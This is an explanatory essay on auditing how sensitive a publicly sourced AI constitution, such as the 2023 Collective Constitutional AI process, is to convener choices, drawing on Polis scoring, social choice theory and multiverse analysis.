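# Testing whether a collective decision survives a change in the options put to people

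## How public statements become rules for an AI system

In AI development, a constitution is a written list of principles for training a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Anthropic, an American AI company, developed this training method. For each of many prompts, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Training then makes the model more likely to give responses like the ones picked. Anthropic's employees put together the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In 2023 the company tried another source for the principles, asking about a thousand Americans what rules a chatbot should follow.

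Even when the public votes on the rules, staff make many of the decisions. They write the statements that the first participants see, and they delete spam, along with some statements that other people might have kept. Software sorts the voters into groups, and staff choose how many of the winning statements to keep and how to word them for training. A sensitivity audit tests how much those choices matter. The auditor repeats the process, or only the analysis of its votes, with at least one choice changed, and compares the new list of rules with the old one. If a rule drops out whenever a different team writes the opening statements, there is only a weak case for calling it the public's rule.

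### The steps in order

The convener is the organisation that runs the process and controls its settings. It recruits participants and writes seed statements so that the first people to arrive have something to vote on. Participants vote and may add their own statements, which the convener moderates by accepting, rejecting or rewording them. The seed statements and the submissions that pass moderation make up the option menu, which is the full set of statements participants can vote on. Software sorts participants who voted alike into opinion groups and scores each statement by its support across the groups. The convener then sets a cut-off score, merges statements with nearly the same meaning, and rewords what remains as instructions for training.

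Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, divides the work of online deliberation platforms into collecting ideas, collecting people's attitudes to those ideas, and making sense of the result. Neither his scheme nor Polis, the open-source platform that Anthropic used, covers the steps after that. The convener of an AI consultation sets the cut-off, merges statements and rewords them by hand, with no settled practice to follow.

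*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberately simple interface that shows participants one short statement at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply. The votes go into a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where +1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. Most cells stay empty because a busy conversation soon has more statements than anyone will vote on.

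The software partly determines which cells fill up. Polis draws the next statement at random, but gives more weight to statements that are new to the conversation, that people tend to agree with, or that help to tell participants apart. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) worked out the strength of these weights from the source code. After ten votes, a statement that everybody has agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everybody has rejected, other things being equal. A few early passes can also make a statement unlikely to appear for a long time. Polis used this weighting from 2018 to 2025, a period that includes Anthropic's process.

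Gelauff also gathered the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, which give some idea of what conveners usually do. The median convener wrote 23 seed statements, and in the median conversation seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the time it closed. About half of the conveners turned on strict moderation, which hides each new statement from participants until a moderator approves it. Conveners cannot edit a statement, but they can reject it and enter a replacement. Polis does not notify participants whether their own statements were approved.

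### The score

The usual score is group-aware consensus, or GAC. For each opinion group Polis estimates the share of the group that agrees with the statement, and it then multiplies the shares together:

$$P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)=\frac{A_g(s)+1}{N_g(s)+2},\qquad \mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, $N_g(s)$ is the number in that group who voted on it, including passes, and $G$ is the set of groups. The result lies between 0 and 1. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half for a statement with no votes yet and prevent division by zero.

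Multiplying the groups' levels of support lowers the score of a statement that divides them. If 95% of one group and 30% of another back a statement, it scores 0.285, however large the first group is. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.563. The designers intended this effect. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, an explainer from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, even one small group that unites against a statement should be able to keep its score down.

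In this formula, a pass counts in the denominator, so it lowers a score as much as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 also lower the score of a popular statement when it has few votes. If nine in ten people in each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.694 with ten votes from each group and 0.796 with a hundred from each. The score also depends on the groups, which Polis finds by placing voters on a two-dimensional map and clustering neighbours. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with these groups.

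### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had begun that year to run "Alignment Assemblies", trials of ways for the public to shape AI. CIP's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the joint project as a pilot of one such method. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) give the full procedure in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post of the same title discusses the judgement calls one by one.

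One of the team's decisions was which platform to use. It considered two alternatives to Polis. The first was All Our Ideas, which shows people two statements and asks which they prefer. The team built a prototype on it but dropped it at the last minute. The second was Remesh, which typically works with groups that the convener names in advance. Remesh scores a statement by its approval in the least favourable group, whereas Polis multiplies the approval levels of all the groups together, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Structure of Bridging*.

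A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Because earlier pilots had drawn gibberish and off-topic submissions, the conveners invited only people who reported both discussing generative AI with friends or family in the past month and reading news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than these criteria, so the sample represents adults who were already following the subject.

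The team wrote 21 seed statements. Seven drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. The team wrote the rest for variety, and included several because it expected people to disagree about them, such as one saying the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. Pilots without seed statements had gone badly, with participants unsure what to propose.

Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, and they contributed 1,127 statements. CIP alone moderated them, using criteria the partners had set beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased, technically infeasible or about product features. This left 275 statements. CIP therefore rejected about three quarters of what participants submitted, compared with about 45% rejected by conveners across the conversations that Gelauff sorted by type.

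Much of the deleted material was presumably junk, but Anthropic concedes that some of the deletions are debatable. The statement "The AI should report illegal activity" was deleted on the grounds that the model could not report anything, which was true of a chatbot in 2023. Whether an AI should report crimes is still a question of values, and the final constitution does not address it.

Participants cast 38,252 votes. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but with 1,002 people the average would be 38. The published chart of opinion groups shows 1,094 participants because it uses the data from before cleaning, and the average of 34 may come from a similar uncleaned total. An auditor would want to resolve this early, since every percentage depends on which participants are counted. With either average, a typical participant judged only one statement in seven or eight. This is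 normal for Polis. Blair and colleagues report that in the median Polis dataset of a public archive, participants had cast 15.5% of the possible votes.

Polis found two opinion groups. GAC scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70, so many statements were popular with both groups, and the conveners had to choose a cut-off. They based it on Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. Two people independently split the public statements into distinct ideas and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then took statements from the top of the GAC ranking until they had 95 ideas, which put the effective cut-off at 0.723. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point. They matched Anthropic's constitution because they had not modified their training algorithms and thought these were more likely to succeed on a text of familiar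 length and density. They also mention alternatives, such as keeping every statement and weighting it by its score in training.

A cut-off of 0.723 lies just above the median, probably where many statements have similar scores. A rough calculation shows the role of chance near the cut-off. If the votes had been spread evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received at most about 139, with about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. The score of a statement with 85% agreement in each group would then have a standard error of about 0.05. With a different draw of voters, statements scoring between 0.67 and 0.77 could easily have landed on the other side of the cut-off.

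Three people then independently compared the statements to decide which to merge, and settled their differences by consensus. For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one. Anthropic reports some debate about merging and is not sure that it made the right trade-off. Keeping the duplicates would in a sense have preserved majority opinion better, but some participants had submitted an idea without seeing that others had submitted it too. The finished text has 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints alongside the 58 in the company's own constitution.

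Finally, staff reworded each statement to fit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Nobody voted on the merged or reworded versions. The rewording usually looks harmless, but it can change a statement's meaning. For example, one of the statements put to people was that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. Under the constitution, the grader must choose the response that is least likely to provide information without that confidence. This replaces a ban with a comparison, so when both responses are overconfident, the grader can follow the rule by choosing the better one.

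### The seeds, and the rerun that has not happened

Anthropic remarks that decisions of this kind usually go undisclosed. The partners disclosed theirs and released anonymised data and code, so anyone can examine those decisions. Both accounts judge, without testing it, that the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because with 275 statements to vote on, only the first few voters were more likely to see a seed than a participant's statement.

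This covers only exposure, and only partly. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements in Polis collect more votes than late ones, and under the formula more votes can raise a statement's score even when the rate of agreement stays the same. The statement in the earlier example, with 90% agreement in both groups, misses a cut-off of 0.723 with ten votes from each group but clears it with a hundred. The vote data could show whether any real statement in 2023 missed the cut-off because it had too few votes.

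Seed statements can also become principles themselves. Nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution, either almost word for word or inside a merged principle. This is about what would be expected, since a little under half of all statements scored above the cut-off. Five of the seven seeds that drew on Anthropic's constitution reappear, but seven is too few to support a conclusion.

Anthropic gives two examples of public principles that resemble its own. One of them, concerning "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", takes its wording from a seed statement that was inspired by Anthropic's constitution and supplied by the conveners. Participants' endorsement of the statement is some evidence that they support the idea, but poor evidence that the public arrived at it independently.

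For other seeds, participants submitted similar statements of their own. One wrote that the AI "should not wish to eradicate humans", and the team merged this with the seed about not threatening humanity. The idea might well have survived without that seed. Testing this would take an ablation, which is a rerun with one element removed, in this case the seed. But an ablation wouldn't show whether the participant had seen the seed before writing, so a new process with new people would be a cleaner test.

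Huang and colleagues list sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices as possible future work, but nobody appears to have published one on their data since. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and testing constitutions, reuses the statements that drew the most agreement and the most disagreement, but makes no further use of the votes. It sets the public constitution aside because researchers had created it by modifying the public's statements. Gelauff mentions the project in passing in a study of Polis conversations in general.

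### Three questions and an invented example

An auditor would ask who wrote the options, what the convener removed, and how the software grouped the voters. The auditor could have another team write the seed statements, restore deleted statements or remove accepted ones, and sort the same voters into groups by another method. Regrouping requires only the stored votes, but testing new seed statements requires new participants, as does testing a deleted statement that hardly anyone got to vote on.

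The effects are hard to follow by hand when there are hundreds of statements and the matrix is mostly empty, so this example uses a small invented consultation. Two hundred people each vote on all six statements about a chatbot. The software finds two opinion groups, A with 120 people and B with 80. The convener adopts the four statements with the highest GAC.

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | GAC | Adopted |
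|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Tell the truth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.903 | yes |
| S2 Explain simply | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.828 | yes |
| S3 Stay neutral on politics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.782 | yes |
| S4 Refuse illegal requests | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.748 | yes |
| S5 Protect privacy | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.739 | no |
| S6 Respect free speech | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.540 | no |

The shares are rounded, and the scores leave out the added 1 and 2. With this many voters, including them would lower every score slightly without changing the order.

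S5 misses adoption by 0.009. It has more support than S4 among all 200 people, about 88% against 86%, but loses because group B supports it less than it supports S4. If one more person in group B had agreed with S5, its score would have risen to 0.751 and it would have been adopted instead of S4. One vote would not have displaced S1, and S6 would need far more than one vote to be adopted. The convener's published list would show four rules but not that the fourth was included by a margin of one voter.

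## Deciding which changes to the options should leave the result unchanged

An auditor who reruns a consultation with different options will often get a different list of rules, and some of the differences are not defects in the process. A new rule should displace a worse one, but a rule should not lose its place because a second copy of another rule was submitted. Both are cases of menu dependence, which is any change in the ranking or choice of options that comes from adding or removing other options. The auditor should decide in advance which cases are defects, since it is easy to excuse a result after seeing it.

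Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has several conditions that help in deciding which changes should leave the result unchanged. Their names are easy to confuse, and a process can meet one condition while failing another.

### Three conditions

The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, in 1950. Under IIA, the ranking of the options on a menu depends only on people's preferences among those options. If everyone changes their mind about an option that is not on the menu, the ranking stays the same.

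*Menu independence* requires that the ranking of the remaining options stay the same when the convener removes an option from the menu and nobody's preferences change. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Arrow relied on this condition without listing it, because he had society use a single ranking to choose from every menu.

*Condition α*, from a 1971 article by the economist Amartya Sen, concerns only the choice and ignores the rest of the ranking. If a group chooses an option from a large menu, it must also choose that option from any smaller menu that contains it. Writing $F(Y)$ for the set of options that the group chooses from menu $Y$:

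$$Z\subseteq Y \;\Rightarrow\; Z\cap F(Y)\subseteq F(Z)$$

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, illustrate a violation of condition α with a story usually credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner prefers apple pie to blueberry, but switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Condition α works in only one direction, so an option that wins on a small menu may still lose on a larger one that includes something better.

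Some writers also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for condition α, and several have accused Arrow of confusing that condition with his own IIA. In one argument for IIA, Arrow considered a candidate who dies after the election. He wrote that officials should surely blot out the dead candidate's name on every ballot and work only from the names that remain. Holliday and Pacuit reply that this is at most an argument about how to recount the ballots. Officials can recount them this way using a voting rule that violates both IIA and condition α.

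### A losing option that changes the winner

The Borda count satisfies some of these conditions but not others. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two voters rank B first, C second and A third.

| Option | Points from three voters (A, B, C) | Points from two voters (B, C, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
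| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. If the officials erase C from the ballots and count again, A wins by 3 points to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. C looks irrelevant because all five voters rank it below B, but being ranked above C had earned B five points and A only three.

This recount violates menu independence and condition α. It doesn't violate IIA, because the new totals depend only on how people rank A against B. The officials could instead keep the original totals and declare C ineligible. B would then stay ahead of A whatever else they removed, so the ranking would be menu-independent, but it would violate IIA. If the two voters had ranked B, A, C, they would still prefer B to A, but A would win by 8 points to 7 because of where they ranked C, which is ineligible.

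An auditor therefore learns very little by crossing a statement off the finished list. The ablation has to delete the statement from the data and repeat the count. Ablations test menu independence and condition α. Arrow's IIA seldom comes up in a consultation, because participants vote only on the options they see and the convener never learns what they think of others.

The Borda count matters for AI because a common method of training chatbots behaves like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and an algorithm uses the comparisons to give each response a reward score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that the standard algorithm ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. In the example, B beats A on 40% of ballots and C on 100%, an average of 70%, while A beats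 both B and C on 60%, an average of 60%. A chatbot trained on these comparisons would learn to prefer B, but it would learn to prefer A if C were left out of the data.

GAC avoids this particular problem, since deleting one statement leaves the other scores alone unless the software then sorts the voters into different groups.

### The case for strict independence

According to Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, Arrow's main argument for IIA was that it prevents agenda manipulation. Agenda manipulation means influencing a decision by controlling which options people consider. Tideman (1987) opens *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with a case from his childhood. At twelve, he was running for class treasurer against Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte.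 He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

A convener who writes seed statements has the same opportunity and can use it unintentionally. For example, a team might draft five versions of a rule it has thought about a lot and only one of every other rule.

Strict independence protects against this without examining anyone's motives. If removing a losing option changes the winner, the process fails, and nobody has to argue about whether the option was relevant. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin add another argument by showing that majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies IIA, strategy-proofness (no voter can gain by misreporting a preference) and four other conditions.

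But majority rule can't always meet such a strict standard. Suppose one voter ranks X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y. Two of the three voters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, which is called a majority cycle. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers some other option to it, so removing the third option changes the winner. Declaring a three-way tie doesn't help, because each tied option would lose to one of the others if the third were removed. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that no voting method can satisfy condition α if it always follows the majority when there are only two options. Arrow's theorem is a broader result of the same type. With three or more options, no method can meet IIA and menu independence while also producing a complete and consistent ranking, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator.

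Vannucci argues that the need for IIA depends on when people settle the agenda. If they settle it first and then state their preferences over it, protection against agenda manipulation is closely tied to IIA. Adding even a very weak requirement that the outcome respond to different people's preferences then leaves only one rule, which declares every option tied whatever the voters want. If people instead propose the agenda and rank all the admissible options at the same time, many reasonable rules resist manipulation without IIA. A Polis consultation falls between the two, since the convener fixes the seed statements beforehand and participants add more during the voting. The comparison is loose because the voters themselves set the agenda in Vannucci's models.

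### When the menu gives people a reason

Sen argued that a sensible chooser need not ignore the rest of the menu. In an example from 1993, which Peitler and Schlag retell, a guest at dinner sees one apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing. With two apples left, the same guest takes one. This violates condition α, but the guest is consistent, because taking an apple means something different when it is the last one.

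In another example from the same article, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person doesn't want cocaine in either case, but its addition to the menu reveals something about the acquaintance.

IIA faces a similar objection. Peitler and Schlag take their example from the economist David Pearce, who imagines a choice between two outcomes for five children. Under outcome x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under outcome y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer x. If the worse of the two outcomes counts as 0 for each child and the better as 1, x totals 4 and y totals 1. If each child's scale runs instead from that child's own death to 1,001 toys, losing one toy barely lowers a child's score, so x still totals 4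 but y totals almost 5. The second scale gets this right, but it requires information about outcomes that are not on offer, such as the death of one of the other four, which IIA does not allow.

Peitler and Schlag want to keep some form of independence, so they limit what can count as context. They call an option comparable if every individual would value it the same as some lottery over the other options, which means that nobody considers it better than the best of the others or worse than the worst. Removing a comparable option must not change the ranking, but removing one that lies outside somebody's range may. An auditor can't apply this condition directly to votes of agree, disagree or pass, because they don't record how strongly people feel, but it is still a reason to look closely at extreme options.

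Holliday and Pacuit make a different exception, for majority cycles. They use "defeat" for a collective verdict that one option beats another. Under their condition, coherent IIA, if X defeats Y, then X must still defeat Y after other options are removed or the majorities in other pairings shrink, provided that nobody changes their mind about X and Y. Adding an option may create or strengthen a cycle, so the group may then withdraw its verdict that X defeats Y, but it may not reverse it. The Borda example breaks this condition, since removing C changes the verdict from B defeating A to A defeating B.

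Coherent IIA and five more familiar conditions together lead to a voting rule called Split Cycle. The rule finds the narrowest win in every majority cycle, discards those wins and treats all the others as defeats. Some other ways of weakening IIA give less protection. The economist Eric Maskin proposed letting the ranking of two options also depend on which other options each voter places between them. The Borda count satisfies that condition, as Holliday and Pacuit observe, so the condition does not prevent C from deciding the contest between A and B.

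### Clones and spoilers

Even people who accept Sen's examples can agree that duplicate options should make no difference. Tideman calls a set of options clones if no voter ranks any other option between two of them or level with one of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone does not change whether a member of the set wins or whether any particular option outside the set wins.

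B and C in the Borda example are clones, because all five voters rank C immediately below B. C's presence gives B the win. In the election for treasurer, a near-duplicate had the opposite effect, because Charlotte took votes from Michelle. An auditor can't assume that duplicates always help or always harm the idea they repeat, because the effect depends on the voting rule.

Approval voting is the closest to Polis of the rules that Tideman discusses. Voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If everyone who approves one clone also approves the others, the number of clones doesn't affect whether one of them wins. But voters may approve only their favourite clone, which splits the vote as it did for the class treasurer.

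Exact clones are rare in large votes. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, although parties often fielded several candidates. He therefore studied near-clones, which most voters rank side by side. Under strict independence, removing a winner should make its near-clone win. He proved that any rule that follows the majority between two options will violate this in some election, however close the near-clones are. Suppose that 50 voters rank X, Y, Z, another 50 rank Z, Y, X, and one ranks X, Z, Y. Everybody places Y next to Z, and all but one place X next to Y. If X wins, removing it should make Y win, but Z beats Y by 51 votes to 50. If Y or Z wins, removing the winner should make the other win, but X beats each of them by 51 to 50.

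Delemazure also measured how often this happens with real votes. In one of his sources, an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. Of the 2,581 sets of rankings, 36.5% contained exact clones, about twice the share that random rankings would produce. He then tested near-clones, which were pairs of statements that four of the five people had ranked side by side. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, is fully independent of exact clones, but it met the condition for only 85% of the near-clones. The Borda count met it for 71%. Results from such small groups probably overstate the problem for a consultation with a thousand voters, but they show that a rule with a formal guarantee still needs to be checked with a rerun.

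A losing option can also change the winner even if it isn't a clone of another option. Holliday and Pacuit call a rule immune to spoilers if adding an option C never stops A from winning when a majority prefers A to C and C itself loses. Instant-runoff voting fails this test. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, majorities preferred the Democrat, Andy Montroll, to each of the other candidates. He would have beaten the eventual winner, Bob Kiss, if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not run. An audit that only added and removed duplicates would miss a spoiler like Wright.

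Tideman's definition doesn't depend on what the options mean. Delemazure found exact clones in 46% of figure skating competitions because judges often rank skaters of similar skill next to each other, but those skaters aren't copies of one another. Likewise, "Tell the truth" and "Explain simply" attract similar votes in the invented consultation, but they are different rules, and dropping either would lose something. Procaccia and colleagues' definition suits an audit better. Their approximate clones are close in content, such as two responses that differ by a single synonym, and everyone values them almost equally. In a consultation, too, a clone should mean nearly the same as an existing option, with similar votes as supporting evidence.

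### A working test

The auditor can sort the changes into three kinds by asking whether each one gives participants a new reason to judge the options differently.

| Change | Should the result move? |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing a clone | No |
| Rewording a statement without changing its meaning | No |
| Using another competent moderator | No |
| Having a different person write the same statement | No |
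| Adding a real compromise | It may |
| Adding an option that reveals a relevant fact | It may |
| Adding an extreme option that makes another look moderate | People disagree |

Suppose a participant in the invented consultation adds a clone, "Never lie", and 94% of each group agrees with it. It scores 0.884 and takes second place, which pushes S4, "Refuse illegal requests", off the list of four. The scores of the original statements have not changed, so the ranking passes the test of menu independence. Condition α also holds, because it allows an option chosen from a smaller menu to lose on a larger one. But the list now has two rules about honesty and none about illegal requests, which the auditor should record as a defect. The votes are sound, and the defect comes from the convener's practice of filling four places without checking for duplicates.

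Now suppose the new statement is a compromise on free speech: "Discuss any lawful opinion, but do not help anyone harass people." Group A agrees by 93% and group B by 90%, giving a score of 0.837. This also takes second place and pushes out S4. But this change in the result is legitimate, because people now have a rule they could not vote for before, and both groups like it much better than the original statement on free speech, S6, which only 60% of group B supported.

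A change of moderator is harder to classify because it may bring back a real option. In 2023, another competent moderator might have kept the deleted statement about reporting illegal activity. If participants had then adopted it, they would have had a good reason. But the public's rules should not depend on which moderator read the statement. The auditor can accept the votes on the restored statement and still record a defect in the moderation, perhaps with advice to put borderline statements to the vote.

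An added option can change votes by telling people a fact or by giving them a contrast with the other options, and the resulting votes can be identical. Suppose somebody adds "The chatbot should tell users that staff may read their conversations." Some members of group B had not known this, and the group's support for S5, "Protect privacy", rises from 77% to 80%. The score of S5 becomes 0.768, and it replaces S4. The change is legitimate if staff really may read the conversations, because participants have learned something relevant, but if that is false, the added statement has misled them.

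Suppose instead that the new statement is "The chatbot should forget everything a user tells it." Few people agree with it, but S5 looks moderate by comparison, and its support in group B again rises to 80%. A defender of strict independence would call this manipulation, since nobody has learned anything about privacy. Someone persuaded by Peitler and Schlag might answer that the extreme option has put the moderate one into perspective. Both views fit the vote totals, so the auditor should report that S5 is adopted when the extreme statement is included and rejected when it isn't, and explain why people disagree about which result to prefer.

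Sorting the changes this way is itself a value judgement. Sen held that violations of condition α are easy to understand once someone spells out the context, which the votes do not contain. Refusing to sort is not neutral either, because an auditor who counted every change in the result as a defect would be treating the compromise on free speech as no better than the second copy of a rule about lying.

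The more serious worry is that a convener will call every unwelcome change legitimate. Peitler and Schlag raise the same problem about an earlier theory that lets the planner decide which outcomes are relevant. They warn that, without further restrictions, the planner could justify almost any decision by picking the relevant outcomes to suit it. The best protection is for somebody other than the convener to classify each change and write down the reason before the rerun. People who would gain from different results should review the classifications, and any change they can't agree on should be classed as disputed.

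## Listing the defensible choices and planning the reruns

After classifying the possible changes, the auditor has to decide which to run and in what combinations. Changing one setting at a time can miss some failures, because a rule might survive a stricter moderator or a different number of opinion groups but drop out when both change together. Psychologists had the same problem with their own data and developed multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of analytic choices and reporting all the results.

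### How the method works

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrates the method on two published studies of fertility, religion and politics. In one, 275 women answered questions about their religiosity, relationships and menstrual cycles. The original researchers reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect) was 0.012, below the conventional limit of 0.05.

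To get that number from the questionnaires, the researchers had made five choices about processing the data, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile. Steegen et al. listed reasonable alternatives for each choice, taking them where possible from earlier papers by the same researchers. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They removed 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that excluded women based on their reported cycle length but used their computed cycle length to date their next period. Then they ran the same test on the remaining 120 versions of the data, and only 7 gave a significant result.

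The other study shows how a multiverse can reveal why results disagree. Its result on social attitudes was significant in 49% of 210 combinations, and Steegen et al. arranged the p-values in a grid by the choices behind them to see why. One answer on the questionnaire was "dating or involved with only one partner". Almost every combination that counted women who chose this answer as single gave a significant result, and no combination that counted them as in a relationship did. Steegen et al. proposed asking a clearer question. An auditor may find a similar ambiguity, such as a moderation criterion that two moderators read differently.

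*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; journal version 2020) presents a related method and a way to plot its results. A specification is one complete set of choices, and it counts as reasonable if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and doesn't repeat another specification in the set. The paper's example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening. Estimates from the 1,728 reasonable specifications ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and only 37 specifications supported the claim with a statistically significant result.

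A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest. A panel underneath has a row for every option, with a dot below each estimate that used it. If the dots in one row bunch under one end of the curve, that option probably pushes the result in that direction. In the hurricane data, the few negative estimates came from an unusual combination of options.

Simonsohn and colleagues finish by testing the whole curve. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes many times and rerun all the specifications to see what curves chance would produce. A consultation has no single effect to test this way, but its auditor also needs to know how much the results differ by chance alone.

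### A grid for a public consultation

A consultation like the one in 2023 might have the following grid.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Seed statements | The convener's; another team's | 2 |
| Moderation | The original policy; a stricter one; a looser one that removes only spam and abuse | 3 |
| Merging | Merge only near-identical wordings; merge all statements of the same idea | 2 |
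| Opinion groups | Two, three, four or five | 4 |
| Missing votes, when sorting people into groups | Fill in the statement's average vote; fill in zero | 2 |
| Cut-off | A fixed number of ideas; a fixed score; a minimum level of support in every group | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers of options for each choice gives 288 combinations. *Multicurious*, a practical guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), suggests deciding whether to include an option by asking if a researcher could defend it to reviewers if it were the only one used. For a consultation, the test is whether the convener could defend it to the public.

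Short and colleagues also advise judging whole combinations, since two sensible options may not be sensible together. In the grid above, a fixed GAC cut-off can conflict with the number of groups. GAC is a product over the groups, so a fixed score becomes harder to reach as the number of groups rises. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so it would pass the 2023 cut-off of 0.723 with three groups but miss it with four. The auditor could drop the mismatched combinations, but it is better to restate the cut-off as a level of support per group. With two groups, 0.723 corresponds to about 85% support in each. The equivalent cut-offs are 0.61 for three groups, 0.52 for four and 0.44 for five. With these, the auditor can keep all 288 combinations.

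Some defensible choices change what is being measured. A convener could reasonably ignore the groups and rank statements by their support among all participants. That ranking measures what most people want, while GAC measures what every group accepts, so a difference between the two rankings doesn't show whether either is stable. To handle this problem, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort alternatives into equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain, and Short and colleagues adopt their scheme. The majority ranking is non-equivalent, so the auditor should give it a separate grid. The moderation policies are uncertain cases and can stay in the original grid if the auditor reports their effect separately.

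### Which reruns need new votes

Fixing the seed statements leaves 144 combinations. The auditor can use the stored votes to run the 96 that have the original or the stricter moderation policy, because merging, regrouping, filling in missing votes and changing the cut-off all happen after the voting, and the auditor can imitate a stricter moderator by deleting columns from the vote matrix. The imitation is only approximate, because if a moderator had really rejected a statement, participants would not have read it and the software would have shown them something else.

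The other 48 combinations use the looser policy, so they need votes on statements that participants never saw. One extra round of voting can provide the votes for all 48. The new voters must also vote on many of the old statements so that the software can place these voters in the existing opinion groups.

Changing the seed statements adds another 144 combinations. The auditor can get all of these by running one new process with the loosest moderation policy, then deleting columns to imitate the other two policies. The full grid of 288 therefore takes two new collections of votes, which are most of the work, since the computing takes little.

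The seed comparison is also the easiest to misread, because a different list may result from the seeds or just from having different people. Recruiting one pool of participants and assigning them at random to the two seed sets removes any systematic difference between the groups. The results can still differ by chance, so an auditor with enough money should run each seed set more than once.

### Inclusion shares

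In ordinary multiverse work, each run produces a number, such as an estimated number of deaths. A consultation produces a list, so the auditor needs a different summary. For each statement $s$, the inclusion share is

$$I(s)=\frac{\text{number of reruns that adopt } s}{\text{number of reruns that offer } s}$$

The denominator counts only reruns in which people could vote for the statement. A statement that only the looser moderator accepts is put to people in 48 of the 144 combinations with the original seeds, and counting the other 96 as rejections would attribute the moderator's decision to the public. The auditor should print the count next to the share, because 40 out of 48 is weaker evidence than 120 out of 144, even though the share is the same.

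The invented consultation is small enough to show every rerun. In one version, a participant has added the clone "Never lie", which ranks second. The convener can merge it with S1, "Tell the truth", or leave it separate, and can adopt four statements or five. The convener can also sort the voters with either of two clustering methods. The second method moves ten people from group A to group B. All ten agreed with S5, "Protect privacy", but only seven agreed with S4, "Refuse illegal requests", so S5 now scores 0.764 and S4 scores 0.739. The order of the other statements stays the same. These three choices make eight reruns, and S1, S2 and S3 are adopted in all eight.

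| Rerun | "Never lie" | Clustering | Places | Other statements adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merged | Original | 4 | S4 |
| 2 | Merged | Other | 4 | S5 |
| 3 | Merged | Original | 5 | S4, S5 |
| 4 | Merged | Other | 5 | S4, S5 |
| 5 | Separate | Original | 4 | "Never lie" |
| 6 | Separate | Other | 4 | "Never lie" |
| 7 | Separate | Original | 5 | "Never lie", S4 |
| 8 | Separate | Other | 5 | "Never lie", S5 |

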